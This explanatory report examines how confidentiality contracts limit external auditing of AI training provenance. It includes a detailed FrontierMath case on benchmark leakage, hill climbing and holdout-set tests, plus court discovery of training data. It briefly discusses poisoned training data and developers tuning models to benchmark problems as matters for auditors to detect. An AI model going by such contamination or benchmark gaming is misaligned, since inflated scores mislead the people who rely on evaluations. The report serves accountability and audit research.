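# How confidentiality contracts between AI developers limit external auditing of training provenance

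## What an auditor of training data needs and what the contracts forbid

AI developers train their models on large collections of text, images, code and other material, and often on other models as well. They gather some of this from the open web and get much of the rest under contract from publishers, data vendors, firms that hire people to write examples, and other AI developers. Many of these contracts require the parties to keep information secret, so a developer may have to breach one to show an outsider where its model came from. This can obstruct an external auditor, meaning a person or body outside the developer that checks claims about a model under a contract or legal mandate, even when the developer is willing to help.

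Training provenance is the record of what a developer trained a model on, where each part came from, and what rights the developer had to use it. Model lineage is the part of that record that covers the base model the developer started from and any models whose outputs went into the training data. (Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.) Usage varies. The book *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses "lineage" for the operational history of any data and "provenance" for the wider record that adds ownership, custody and licensing. It argues that, for a model trained on a web crawl, whether the developer obtained the content lawfully matters more than the list of addresses.

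Auditors of training provenance check whether the developer had the right to use the data and whether anyone planted poisoned data to make the model misbehave. They also look for test questions that leaked into the training data, which would inflate the model's scores, and for traits the model picked up from another model. An auditor can check rights from the licences without reading the data, but searching for leaked test questions requires either the data itself or someone trustworthy to run the search. To check for inherited traits, the auditor first needs to know which other model was involved.

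Tests of the finished product can reveal a problem without revealing its cause. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, give the hypothetical case of an insurer whose AI system charges more in some parts of town. An auditor can find the pattern by submitting test applications, but needs access to the insurer's systems to trace it to old accident data, from a time when those areas had unusually many young drivers.

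### The records

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the minimum that a company training its own models should record. For each component of the data, the company should record the sources, collection method, licence and any restrictions. It should also keep its rules for filtering and removing duplicates, the dataset versions used in training, and the history of each checkpoint (a saved snapshot of the model) it releases, with enough detail to repeat the run. If the company started from someone else's model, the auditor also needs that model's identity and version.

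An inventory of datasets is limited evidence of what a model was trained on, since a dataset can be listed but never used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes the datasets that were eligible for training from the batches that a run used, and proposes cryptographic proofs of which batches were used. Without such proofs, an auditor has to compare the inventory with logs and computing records.

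*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what outside auditors would need at the leading companies. It proposes that auditors verify developers' safety and security claims through "deep, secure access to non-public information". Possible sources include training-data summaries, checkpoint histories, training documentation, records of computing use and interviews with staff. The paper sets out four levels of audit, with access depending on how much confidence the audit is meant to give. The lowest level matches the best current practice. The second, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, relies less on the company's own statements, and the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest levels, an auditor should be able to detect that a company has withheld information, for instance by drawing random samples of logs and lineage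 records.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors, like financial auditors, to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access "without adequate justification". If a contract with a data supplier counts as adequate justification, a developer can acquire that justification by signing one. Auditors' own contracts are also usually custom and strictly confidential, sometimes including the evaluator's identity, although OpenAI has published excerpts from some of its own.

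Confidentiality contracts are only part of the reason training data goes undisclosed. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and found that 29.6% declared a base model and 7.1% declared training datasets. Developers can leave those fields blank without being bound by an NDA. In a smaller sample of 3,338 datasets from the same supply chain, 96.5% had no licence file, so even an auditor with full access would often have found no statement of rights there. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) puts 43 of the 105 entries in its table of music systems under a single code for data that is undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web, which does not distinguish secrecy from poor documentation.

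### The clauses

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, or a clause in one, that forbids a party from revealing specified information. A data licence allows a developer to use someone else's data, usually for specified purposes. Under a joint development agreement, two companies build or adapt technology together and divide the rights and secrets between them. One deal can combine these agreements. For example, Microsoft has published a template for training a model on another party's data that allows for a separate NDA.

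Common Paper's *Mutual Non-Disclosure Agreement*, a free standard form that a committee of attorneys drafted, contains the usual terms. It protects whatever a party marks as confidential, whatever the recipient should reasonably understand to be confidential, and the existence and status of the parties' discussions. A developer that signed this form with a newspaper group could not tell an auditor that the two had talked.

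The form bars disclosure to third parties without the other side's written approval, except to employees, advisers and contractors who need the information for the purpose of the agreement. An auditor hired by the developer might qualify for this exception. But the form's default purpose is to evaluate a possible business relationship, and checking a model's origins on behalf of the public is hard to fit under that purpose.

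A compelled-disclosure clause permits disclosure when a law, court or regulator requires it. In Common Paper's version the recipient must, where the law allows, warn the other party first and cooperate if that party seeks confidential treatment. A court can grant such treatment through a protective order, which lets the other side in a lawsuit inspect secret material but restricts its use. A developer can therefore show a partner's file to an auditor without breaching the contract if a statute demands it, but may be in breach if it shows the same file to an auditor it has invited.

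Other terms determine whether the evidence survives. If the other party asks in writing, when the agreement ends or earlier, the recipient must return or destroy the information, except for copies that its normal retention policy or the law allows it to keep. The duty of secrecy lasts one year by default, but for trade secrets it lasts as long as they remain trade secrets.

A data licence can impose both an access limit, which restricts what an auditor may see, and a publication limit, which restricts what someone may say about what they saw. NVIDIA's Data Agreement for Model Training, dated August 15, 2025, lets a company use NVIDIA's datasets only to train its own models internally. ScanCode LicenseDB's *NVIDIA Data Agreement for Model Training 2025*, an entry in a catalogue of licences, links the agreement to a sample of the data for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The access limit is that the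 licensee may not make the datasets available to others. The publication limit is that it may not disclose test results about the datasets without NVIDIA's written consent. This second limit doesn't cover the licensee's own models, so a company that found poisoned documents in the data would need permission to publish that finding but could publish tests showing that its model misbehaved.

The same agreement requires deletion within 14 days of an ordinary termination, with written certification if NVIDIA asks, and allows archival copies only where the law requires them. It has no compelled-disclosure clause. NVIDIA grants no rights in any copyrighted material inside the datasets and makes the licensee responsible for having those rights, so an auditor could not tell from the contract alone whether the training was lawful.

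Neither party may publicly announce that agreement without the other's approval. The data licence for NVIDIA's ASL Project (NVIDIA, 2025) is less restrictive, since it permits a user to credit the data but bars public statements about the agreement. So a licensor can keep the terms of a deal confidential and still let the developer disclose which dataset it used.

ContentX's *Data Licence Agreement* (2026), a vendor's standard form, bars third parties from accessing or using the data "directly or indirectly". It also bars licensees from trying to discover the data's source materials, methodology or composition, except as far as permitted use requires. Trying to discover these things is close to what a provenance audit does. ContentX obtains some of its data from other providers, so its customers may not know the original source either.

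Signed licences are rarely made public, and even a lawsuit over one may reveal little of its text. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its database to Alexi, an AI legal research firm, in 2021 and sued it in November 2025. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), the licence limited Alexi to "internal research purposes" and prohibited commercial or competitive use. Fastcase filed the full text under seal, which LawNext's *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025) attributes to a request from Clio, Fastcase's new owner.

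According to the complaint, Alexi's lawyers had meanwhile acknowledged that Alexi trained its models on the data. They argued that this was exactly what it paid nearly a quarter of a million dollars a year for. MLex's *Alexi says it never violated licensing agreement with Fastcase* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company still maintained that Fastcase could not point to a provision it had broken. Outsiders therefore know what went into the models but cannot read the license agreement that determines whether Alexi had the right to use it.

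Evidence about joint development agreements is thinner and mostly second-hand. Glenn Lockwood, summarising an October 2025 public announcement, writes that Microsoft holds rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods until 2030 or until a panel verifies that artificial general intelligence has arrived, whichever comes first. Under such an agreement, one company's files can contain the other's secrets, so an auditor of either company may need permission from both.

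### Trade secrets and promises

Trade secret law covers only some of this, though developers often describe all of it as trade secrecy. Under the definition in the U.S. Code (2021), information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. An owner can sue anyone who misappropriates such a secret, with or without a contract between them, as the legal blog Written Description (2018) explains. A contract generally binds only its parties, but they can agree to keep nearly any fact confidential.

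Companies use that freedom to escape the limits of trade-secret law, for example by restricting the use of public information. Varadarajan's *The Trade Secret-Contract Interface* (2018) documents this practice, and also shows that confidentiality contracts help owners prove they guarded a secret. ProMarket's *Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (2024) reports on 446 agreements between employers and workers that surfaced in American trade-secret litigation. About 40% did not expressly exclude information that was public or generally known in the industry. Agreements between AI developers may well define confidential information more narrowly, since both sides have lawyers, and Common Paper's form excludes public information.

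If a transparency law exempts trade secrets, a developer should not be able to use the exemption for a fact that is merely embarrassing or subject to an NDA. According to Rutgers Law's description of an article by its professor Camilla Hrdy, developers of closed models rely on a mix of trade-secret and contract law, which has consequences for governments that seek transparency.

Only the party that disclosed confidential information can approve sharing it, so a developer can waive its own secrecy but not a partner's. If an auditor signs an NDA with the developer, the auditor has promised not to leak the information, but the developer still needs the news publisher's approval to share it.

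### Reasons for keeping the secrets

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. The choice and filtering of data can account for much of the difference in quality between models, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who works for several AI companies could carry information between them. They add that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent certain foreign nationals from seeing some information. A detailed description of a developer's filters would also help someone trying to poison its training data.

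Licensors also have an interest in confidentiality, because a publisher negotiating with several developers does not want each to know what the last one paid. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, told the US government that developers should keep records of the copyrighted works they use and publish those records as appropriate, subject to reasonable confidentiality terms in licences. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cites that comment.

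NTIA itself warns that outside access can endanger trade secrets, controls against misuse and the privacy of people in the data. It also lists legal liability as a risk to researchers. Several commenters, it notes, wanted a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified kinds of disclosure or research from liability.

These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. Personal data and unpublished text call for strict access limits, and keeping a price secret does little harm to an audit. There is less reason to hide the name of a dataset or base model, though a licensor may fear that even the name will reveal its strategy.

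Practical measures can address much of the risk of leaks. An auditor can work in a secure environment, a controlled room or computer system where they can examine data but not take it away. Brundage and colleagues note that company lawyers already use such "clean rooms" in mergers. A developer can also host an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access to internal systems. One commenter pointed NTIA to a counterpart in banking, where the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stations teams inside major banks. These arrangements may make a licensor more willing to consent, but they do not replace its consent.

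### An invented example with five inputs

Suppose a company called Larkfield hires an auditor to confirm where its model came from. No law requires the audit. Larkfield crawled the web itself and licensed a news archive on terms like ContentX's, with an added clause that keeps the deal secret. A staffing firm paid people to write sample answers. Larkfield owns the text but must keep the firm's methods and the writers' names confidential. The base model came from a partner under a joint development agreement that denies outsiders access to the model and forbids Larkfield to name the partner. Larkfield also trained on answers from another company's chatbot, whose public terms, like Anthropic's *K12 DPA* for schools, prohibit customers from using the service to train competing models without approval.

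| Input | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can say | Who can lift the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Addresses, filtering logs and, in a secure environment, the pages | Sources, filters and test results, without personal data | Larkfield, except where privacy law applies |
| News archive | Neither the text nor the licence | At most, that the audit left out some data | The publisher |
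| Contractor-written data | The answers and Larkfield's instructions | Quantity, subjects and quality | Larkfield for the text, the staffing firm for the rest |
| Base model | Nothing without the partner's consent | That the audit did not cover the model's full lineage | The partner |
| Another model's outputs | Prompts, answers and payment records | Which model Larkfield used, and how much | Larkfield |

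The archive is harder to audit than it appears from the table. Larkfield's staff could offer to search it for leaked test questions on the auditor's behalf, but a ban on indirect use by third parties may forbid even that. If the licence expires and Larkfield deletes the text, the auditor will be unable to examine the copy that Larkfield trained on, even if the publisher later consents.

Some of the contractors hired to write answers may have pasted them in from a chatbot, which would add an unrecorded model to the data's lineage. Interviews might settle whether they did, but the auditor does not have their names and cannot reach them.

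Even if the partner relented and let the auditor test the base model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), Larkfield could not provide the training records, because it never received them. The partner has those records but may have promised its own suppliers to keep them secret.

No confidentiality clause stops Larkfield from showing an auditor its logs of the chatbot's answers, but the logs would be evidence that it breached the chatbot's terms. Training on a model's outputs has consequences under other licences too. NVIDIA (2023), in the licence for its AI Foundation Models, counts a model distilled from their outputs as a derivative of them. Larkfield therefore has an incentive to mention its NDAs and let the auditor assume that they also cover the chatbot's answers. To guard against this, an auditor can ask for the exact clause behind each refusal or, if the clause is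 itself secret, for the name of someone at the partner company who can confirm it.

If a statute required the audit, Larkfield could rely on any compelled-disclosure clauses in the two contracts covering the archive and the base model, give notice, and show the auditor the files it holds. The auditor would see more, but could publish more only if the statute, the publisher or the partner allowed it.

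## FrontierMath: a benchmark whose funder could not be named

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, built FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). To keep leaked questions from inflating scores, Epoch used new problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could read most of the problems and solutions. Its contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI as the funder until OpenAI was about to announce a record score.

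### From the launch to the apology

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed NDAs covering only the problems. A contractor who later complained publicly said most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch would use their work.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. The best earlier model had scored 2.0%. That day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could read them.

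The contractor's complaint appeared on an online forum in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in reply and confirmed that OpenAI had access to "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Meyer (2025) reported the exchange in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* and asked OpenAI whether it had used that access in training o3, but OpenAI had not answered when the article came out. The AI critic Gary Marcus called on the company to disclose its arrangements with Epoch and say whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly".

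### What the contract forbade

Epoch AI's company post *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the main terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It received the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problem statements. (A holdout set is a group of questions whose answers, and sometimes wording, the tester keeps from the developer.) Epoch could test any company's models on the benchmark and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share questions or answers with anyone else.

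Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch and got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

These terms limited what an external auditor could see as well as what Epoch could say. An auditor needs a copy of the FrontierMath problems to search a training set for them, and Epoch could not supply one without OpenAI's consent, even for an audit of a rival's model. There was good reason to keep the questions confidential, because published questions end up in training data. But hiding the funder's name did not protect the questions, and it kept from readers the fact most likely to make them ask about leaks.

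Epoch's two accounts of the secrecy clause differ in emphasis and perhaps in substance. Besiroglu said in a forum comment that the contract barred Epoch from disclosing either the funding source or OpenAI's access to much of the data. He presented the contract as the main reason the mathematicians had not known, but conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder. In a later company post, Epoch said the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

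Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but allowed it to describe the sponsor in general terms. Besiroglu said Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that it had funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab. If the contract allowed this, Epoch could have told every contributor about the lab funding, probably the fact that mattered most to them, and failed to do so through choice or carelessness.

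The post does not say whether Epoch could also have told contributors that the unnamed sponsor would receive their problems. A mathematician who knew only that an AI company was paying might still have assumed the company would never see the problems.

Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave a third account in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025). He wrote that Epoch had disclosed the OpenAI funding relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked. It is unclear whether Epoch named OpenAI to those contributors.

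Only OpenAI could lift the restriction on naming it, so it was OpenAI that chose to keep its role from the public until December 20, and Epoch had accepted this by signing. Responsibility for the following month is less clear. The company post says that Epoch "didn't clarify the data access and ownership agreement" when it announced the partnership, and does not attribute this to the contract.

### The promise not to train on the problems

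Besiroglu's comment also disclosed "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept this agreement. Epoch had the problems but not OpenAI's training data, and the terms it described gave it no right to inspect that data. Statistical tests can sometimes detect whether a model was trained on particular text, but a negative result would not have proved that OpenAI left the problems out of training.

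A written promise would have made it easier to establish what OpenAI had agreed to and to sue over a breach, but not to detect one. Detecting a breach would have required searching OpenAI's training data for the problems, including reworded versions and any copies that arrived through outside vendors. OpenAI was well placed to arrange such a search because it owned the problems and held the training data, though some of its data suppliers might have had to consent.

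The scope of "model training" is also unclear. A developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by running it on many experimental versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. Researchers call this hill climbing, and *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that it is easier for a company that can run the benchmark whenever it likes. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on social media that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. His statement goes further than the verbal agreement, but outsiders could not verify it either.

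Epoch's own tests gave lower scores than OpenAI's. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, a smaller model, solved over 32% of the problems when it could use a programming tool, while Epoch measured 11%, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that no model had reached 25% in Epoch's runs as of September 2025. GPT-5 came closest, at 24.83%.

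These gaps are weak evidence of leakage, because OpenAI tested its models differently and without Epoch's involvement. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have given the model better supporting software or more computing time, and the scores may also differ because OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 problems while Epoch used 290. Computing limits did matter. Models kept reaching Epoch's limit on how much text they could process per problem, so Epoch raised it tenfold in November 2025.

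### What a holdout set can show

If a model has memorised answers, it should do better on problems whose solutions its developer had than on equally hard problems whose solutions the developer lacked. Suppose a developer has the solutions to 240 problems and the tester holds out 50 more of the same difficulty. Without that access, the developer's model would solve 20% of either group. The table gives the expected results in four invented cases.

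| What the developer did | Solved, of 240 seen | Solved, of 50 held out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made no use of its access | 48 (20%) | 10 (20%) | None |
| Trained the model until it memorised 12 answers | 58 (24%) | 10 (20%) | 4 points |
| Trained the model until it memorised 60 answers | 96 (40%) | 10 (20%) | 20 points |
| Used the seen problems to tune the model for this style of question | 72 (30%) | 15 (30%) | None |

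In the third case, the model has the answers to 60 problems and solves a fifth of the other 180, which adds 36 correct answers. A 20-point gap would be hard to explain by chance. The tester could learn almost nothing from the 4-point gap in the second case, because with groups of this size a model without access to the answers will show a gap of more than six points, in either direction, about a third of the time.

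In the fourth case, there is no gap between the model's scores on the seen and holdout problems. The developer's access raised the score by ten points, but it did so by making the model better at problems of this kind, including ones it has never seen. A holdout set can therefore reveal heavy memorisation, but it can reveal hill climbing only if the hill climbing fits the model to the particular problems in the seen group.

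No holdout set was ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. Besiroglu's comment described one as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but the company post said that Epoch was still finalizing it and that OpenAI would receive the problem statements. A developer with the statements could pay mathematicians to work out the answers. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, personally believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on held-out problems.

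### Later holdout results

The final holdout for the main benchmark, Tiers 1–3, covers 53 of the 290 unpublished problems, and OpenAI has the statements of all 290. Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also commissioned, has a stronger holdout because Epoch withholds both the statements and the solutions for 20 of the 48 unpublished problems.

Epoch AI has published comparisons for several later OpenAI models: GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

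| Model and problem set | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, solved in at least one of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that OpenAI had fitted the model to the problems the company could see. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, but Epoch found that neither this gap nor the model's Tier 4 gap was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one on Tiers 1–3 about one time in six.

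The Tier 4 results are good evidence against wholesale memorisation. They are weaker evidence that access gave OpenAI no advantage, because the 20 held-out problems may be easier for its models, which would hide a modest benefit on the other 28. Epoch could test this by comparing scores on the two sets for a model from a company that had access to neither. If that model showed the same gap, the difference in difficulty would explain it. The three posts report separate scores for the two sets only for OpenAI's models.

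Errors in the benchmark add to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch released a second version in June 2026, after an audit corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more. These included 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. A model gets no credit for a correct solution if the official answer is wrong, so errors concentrated in one group of problems would distort the comparison.

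Testing also reduces the secrecy that a holdout depends on. Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by entering the problems on the ChatGPT website, which sent the held-out statements, but not the solutions, to OpenAI's servers. To test a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Epoch ran it through another hosting company "for data security".

Models from companies without OpenAI's access have since scored as well or better. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's system of that name solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems (48%), which Epoch entered without showing them to the developers. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38%, though the DeepMind system ran with no limit on computing. On the corrected benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). High scores evidently do not require privileged access, but results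 from 2026 cannot show how o3 got its score in 2024.

### What Epoch changed

In its company post, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June 2025, Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. Sevilla wrote that Epoch would own its future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them. Epoch was also considering testing models before release, but worried that NDAs would prevent it from sharing what it learned.

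Epoch AI's later disclosures are more specific. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, Epoch stated that it had signed no NDA and would publish the results whatever they were. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists OpenAI's payments for developing FrontierMath and for a data audit in 2026. However, the original deal remains in effect, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected benchmark.

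Epoch AI built a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, from problems that nobody had solved. It owns the benchmark outright and sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch commits to granting that access uniformly and never exclusively. OpenAI was the only buyer by the launch in July 2026, according to *About FrontierMath*. A buyer could still use the checking programs to tune its models for higher scores, but at the outset there are no solutions for the models to memorise.

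In September 2026, Epoch AI released a benchmark with no secret questions. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 public problems that were all still open in August 2026, so no model trained only on earlier material could have memorised an answer. For later models, Epoch can leave out any problem solved before the model's training cutoff. An outsider can repeat that check without seeing the training data, but has to know the cutoff date, which usually means trusting the developer.

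## Data licences and the copyright cases that opened them

Epoch AI eventually published the main terms of its contract with OpenAI. Companies that license text to AI developers rarely disclose that much, and authors and publishers have had to sue to see what the developers trained on.

Announcements of licensing deals leave out much of what an auditor needs. In October 2024, Reuters reportedly agreed to let Meta use Reuters news in its chatbot for several years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re: Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Production* (2025). That description doesn't make clear whether Meta could train models on the articles or only let the chatbot look them up when answering a question.

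Financial filings sometimes give the total value of a company's data licences. Reddit's prospectus for its 2024 stock-market listing put that total at $203 million, over terms of two to three years. The figure shows that developers pay for this kind of data, but not which developer bought what. American securities rules also let a company black out terms of a contract it files if those terms are immaterial to investors and the company treats them as confidential, though the same terms may matter a great deal to an auditor.

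### What OpenAI told the Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other institutions publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much the makers of large general-purpose models disclose. The average score in December 2025 was 40 out of 100, which Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant drop from the year before. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added questions about how developers acquire data and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

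Two of the index's questions deal with licensed data. A developer gets one point for naming its five largest sources and another for describing how it pays each of them, or for stating that its contracts prohibit it from saying. A developer with such a contract can earn the second point in one sentence, so the index is a rough test of whether contracts explain developers' silence.

OpenAI didn't earn it. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), answers both questions "Not disclosed" and mentions no contract. OpenAI submitted that report itself, according to CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so it could have cited a contract.

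OpenAI's contracts could still be part of the reason, since some may forbid it even to acknowledge a supplier. On the index's question about names, a developer that doesn't answer scores zero, whether its supplier contracts forbid an answer or it prefers not to give one.

But contracts are a poor explanation for most of the other gaps. OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" to 15 of the first 20 questions, which all concern training data. Those 15 include which public datasets it used most, how much data it used in total, and which models generated its synthetic data (material produced by a model rather than a person). A licence with a news publisher would not normally cover any of these. The last question concerns model lineage, and OpenAI would need nobody's permission to name the models if they were its own.

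Seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports. The index team wrote the other six, including those on Anthropic and xAI. A missing answer in those six is weaker evidence about contracts, because the developers did not write the reports.

The index also covers whether any financially independent outsider has direct access to the training data. OpenAI did not disclose that either, although lawyers suing the company had begun searching its data more than a year earlier.

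### How plaintiffs got to see the data

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other during discovery, and a judge can order a party to comply. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the two best-known suits against OpenAI to late 2023, when the Authors Guild and The New York Times accused it of copying their work to train its models. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The plaintiffs needed the training data to show what OpenAI had copied.

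Another group of authors, suing OpenAI in California, negotiated a protocol with the company for inspecting its training data, and a magistrate judge adopted it in 2024. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) describes a secure room and a computer isolated from the internet. According to Futurism, the room was at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, and this was the first time the company had let an outside party view its training data.

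Anthropic agreed to similar rules in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025) sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The plaintiffs give Anthropic the name of each reviewer at least three days before that person's first visit. Reviewers must qualify under the protective order and sign an NDA.
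2. After the first day of inspection, the plaintiffs give five business days' notice of further visits. They can ask Anthropic to install extra search software if they supply it five days ahead.
3. Reviewers show government photo identification, sign a log with their times of entry and exit, and leave phones, cameras, computers and drives outside.
4. They work on an offline computer that holds a directory of the training data and standard tools for searching text. Anthropic may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent unauthorised copying.
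5. They can take notes by hand or on a computer that Anthropic provides. They may write down which files the data contains but may not copy the data itself. At the end of the day they take the electronic notes away under Anthropic's supervision.
6. To obtain a passage for a court filing, they save it in a special folder with its file name and location. Anthropic has five business days to release it or object, and if the sides cannot agree, the plaintiffs can ask the judge to decide.

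An invited auditor might accept most of these restrictions. The important difference is that an auditor who cannot get a passage released cannot ask a judge to order its release.

Rules about who may see confidential documents can exclude people with the most relevant experience. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York governs the authors' suits against OpenAI in that court. Before an expert sees the most sensitive documents, the lawyers who hired the expert must investigate whether he or she has worked or consulted for a direct competitor of the company that produced them. The order defines a competitor as any company that develops AI models, tools or services to sell or offer to the public, which includes many employers of machine-learning researchers.

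Lawyers can still propose an expert who fails this test. They must identify the person to the other side and explain the problem, and can then go ahead unless the other side asks the court to intervene within ten days. The rule addresses the risk, raised by Brundage and colleagues, that an auditor could carry one developer's secrets to another, but it favours academics and professional witnesses over people who have built a large training set.

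### The lost search results

OpenAI made a different arrangement for the newspapers. In the autumn of 2024, it provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which lawyers for the Times and the Daily News could search its training data. The lawyers and their experts spent over 150 hours searching in under three weeks that November, according to eDiscovery Today (2024). On November 14, OpenAI engineers erased all the search data on one of the machines.

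OpenAI recovered most of the deleted data, but without the folder structure and file names. Wiggers (2024), in *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit*, quotes the publishers' letter to the court, in which they said the recovered data could not be used to determine where OpenAI had used the copied articles to build its models. Where a match occurs is as important to an audit of training provenance as the match itself. The publishers' lawyers wrote that they had to recreate the work from scratch. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, put the loss at a week's worth of results.

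An auditor who works on a developer's equipment can evidently lose evidence by accident. Letting the auditor keep a backup that the developer cannot alter would help prevent this. Anthropic's protocol lets reviewers take their notes away each day, but the passages they select stay on Anthropic's computer until the company releases them.

In July 2026, the newspapers alleged that OpenAI could have made the searches easier from the start. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused the company of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content, and asked the court to penalise it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (2026) reports that the newspapers relied on sworn testimony from an OpenAI employee, most of which is blacked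 out in the public court papers.

OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (Associated Press, 2026), and has defended its limits on sharing ChatGPT logs as protecting users' privacy. Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold users' conversations than to refuse to search a training set for newspaper articles. But without reading the testimony, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI misled the court about its tools.

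### From a visit to a copy

Plaintiffs have sometimes obtained the data itself. In January 2025, the judge in the California suit, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, ordered the company to give the authors' lawyers a complete dataset it had used to train GPT-4. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that OpenAI had offered only documents of 20,000 words or more. That would have included most full-length books but left out short stories and excerpts. OpenAI argued that handing over everything would be burdensome and put the data on a less secure system.

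The judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole dataset, so the authors' lawyers could search all of the text. But the judge let OpenAI withhold the dataset's size and technical specifications from the public by keeping them under seal. The parties also had to file a new security plan under seal.

Meta faced a similar demand in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where authors wanted the datasets it had used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the authors, without access to the datasets, could not prove that their books were in them. They only had to show that the search was worthwhile. The judge granted access to the fine-tuning data but, according to Debevoise, refused to make Meta produce the raw data because its size made that unduly burdensome.

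### Can a contract keep a licence out of court?

A licence is harder to obtain than a dataset because the other company that signed it also has an interest in keeping it secret and may not be a party to the lawsuit. The New York protective order includes a procedure for this situation. Suppose authors sued Larkfield, the invented company from the opening section, in a case governed by the same order, and asked for its licence with the news publisher.

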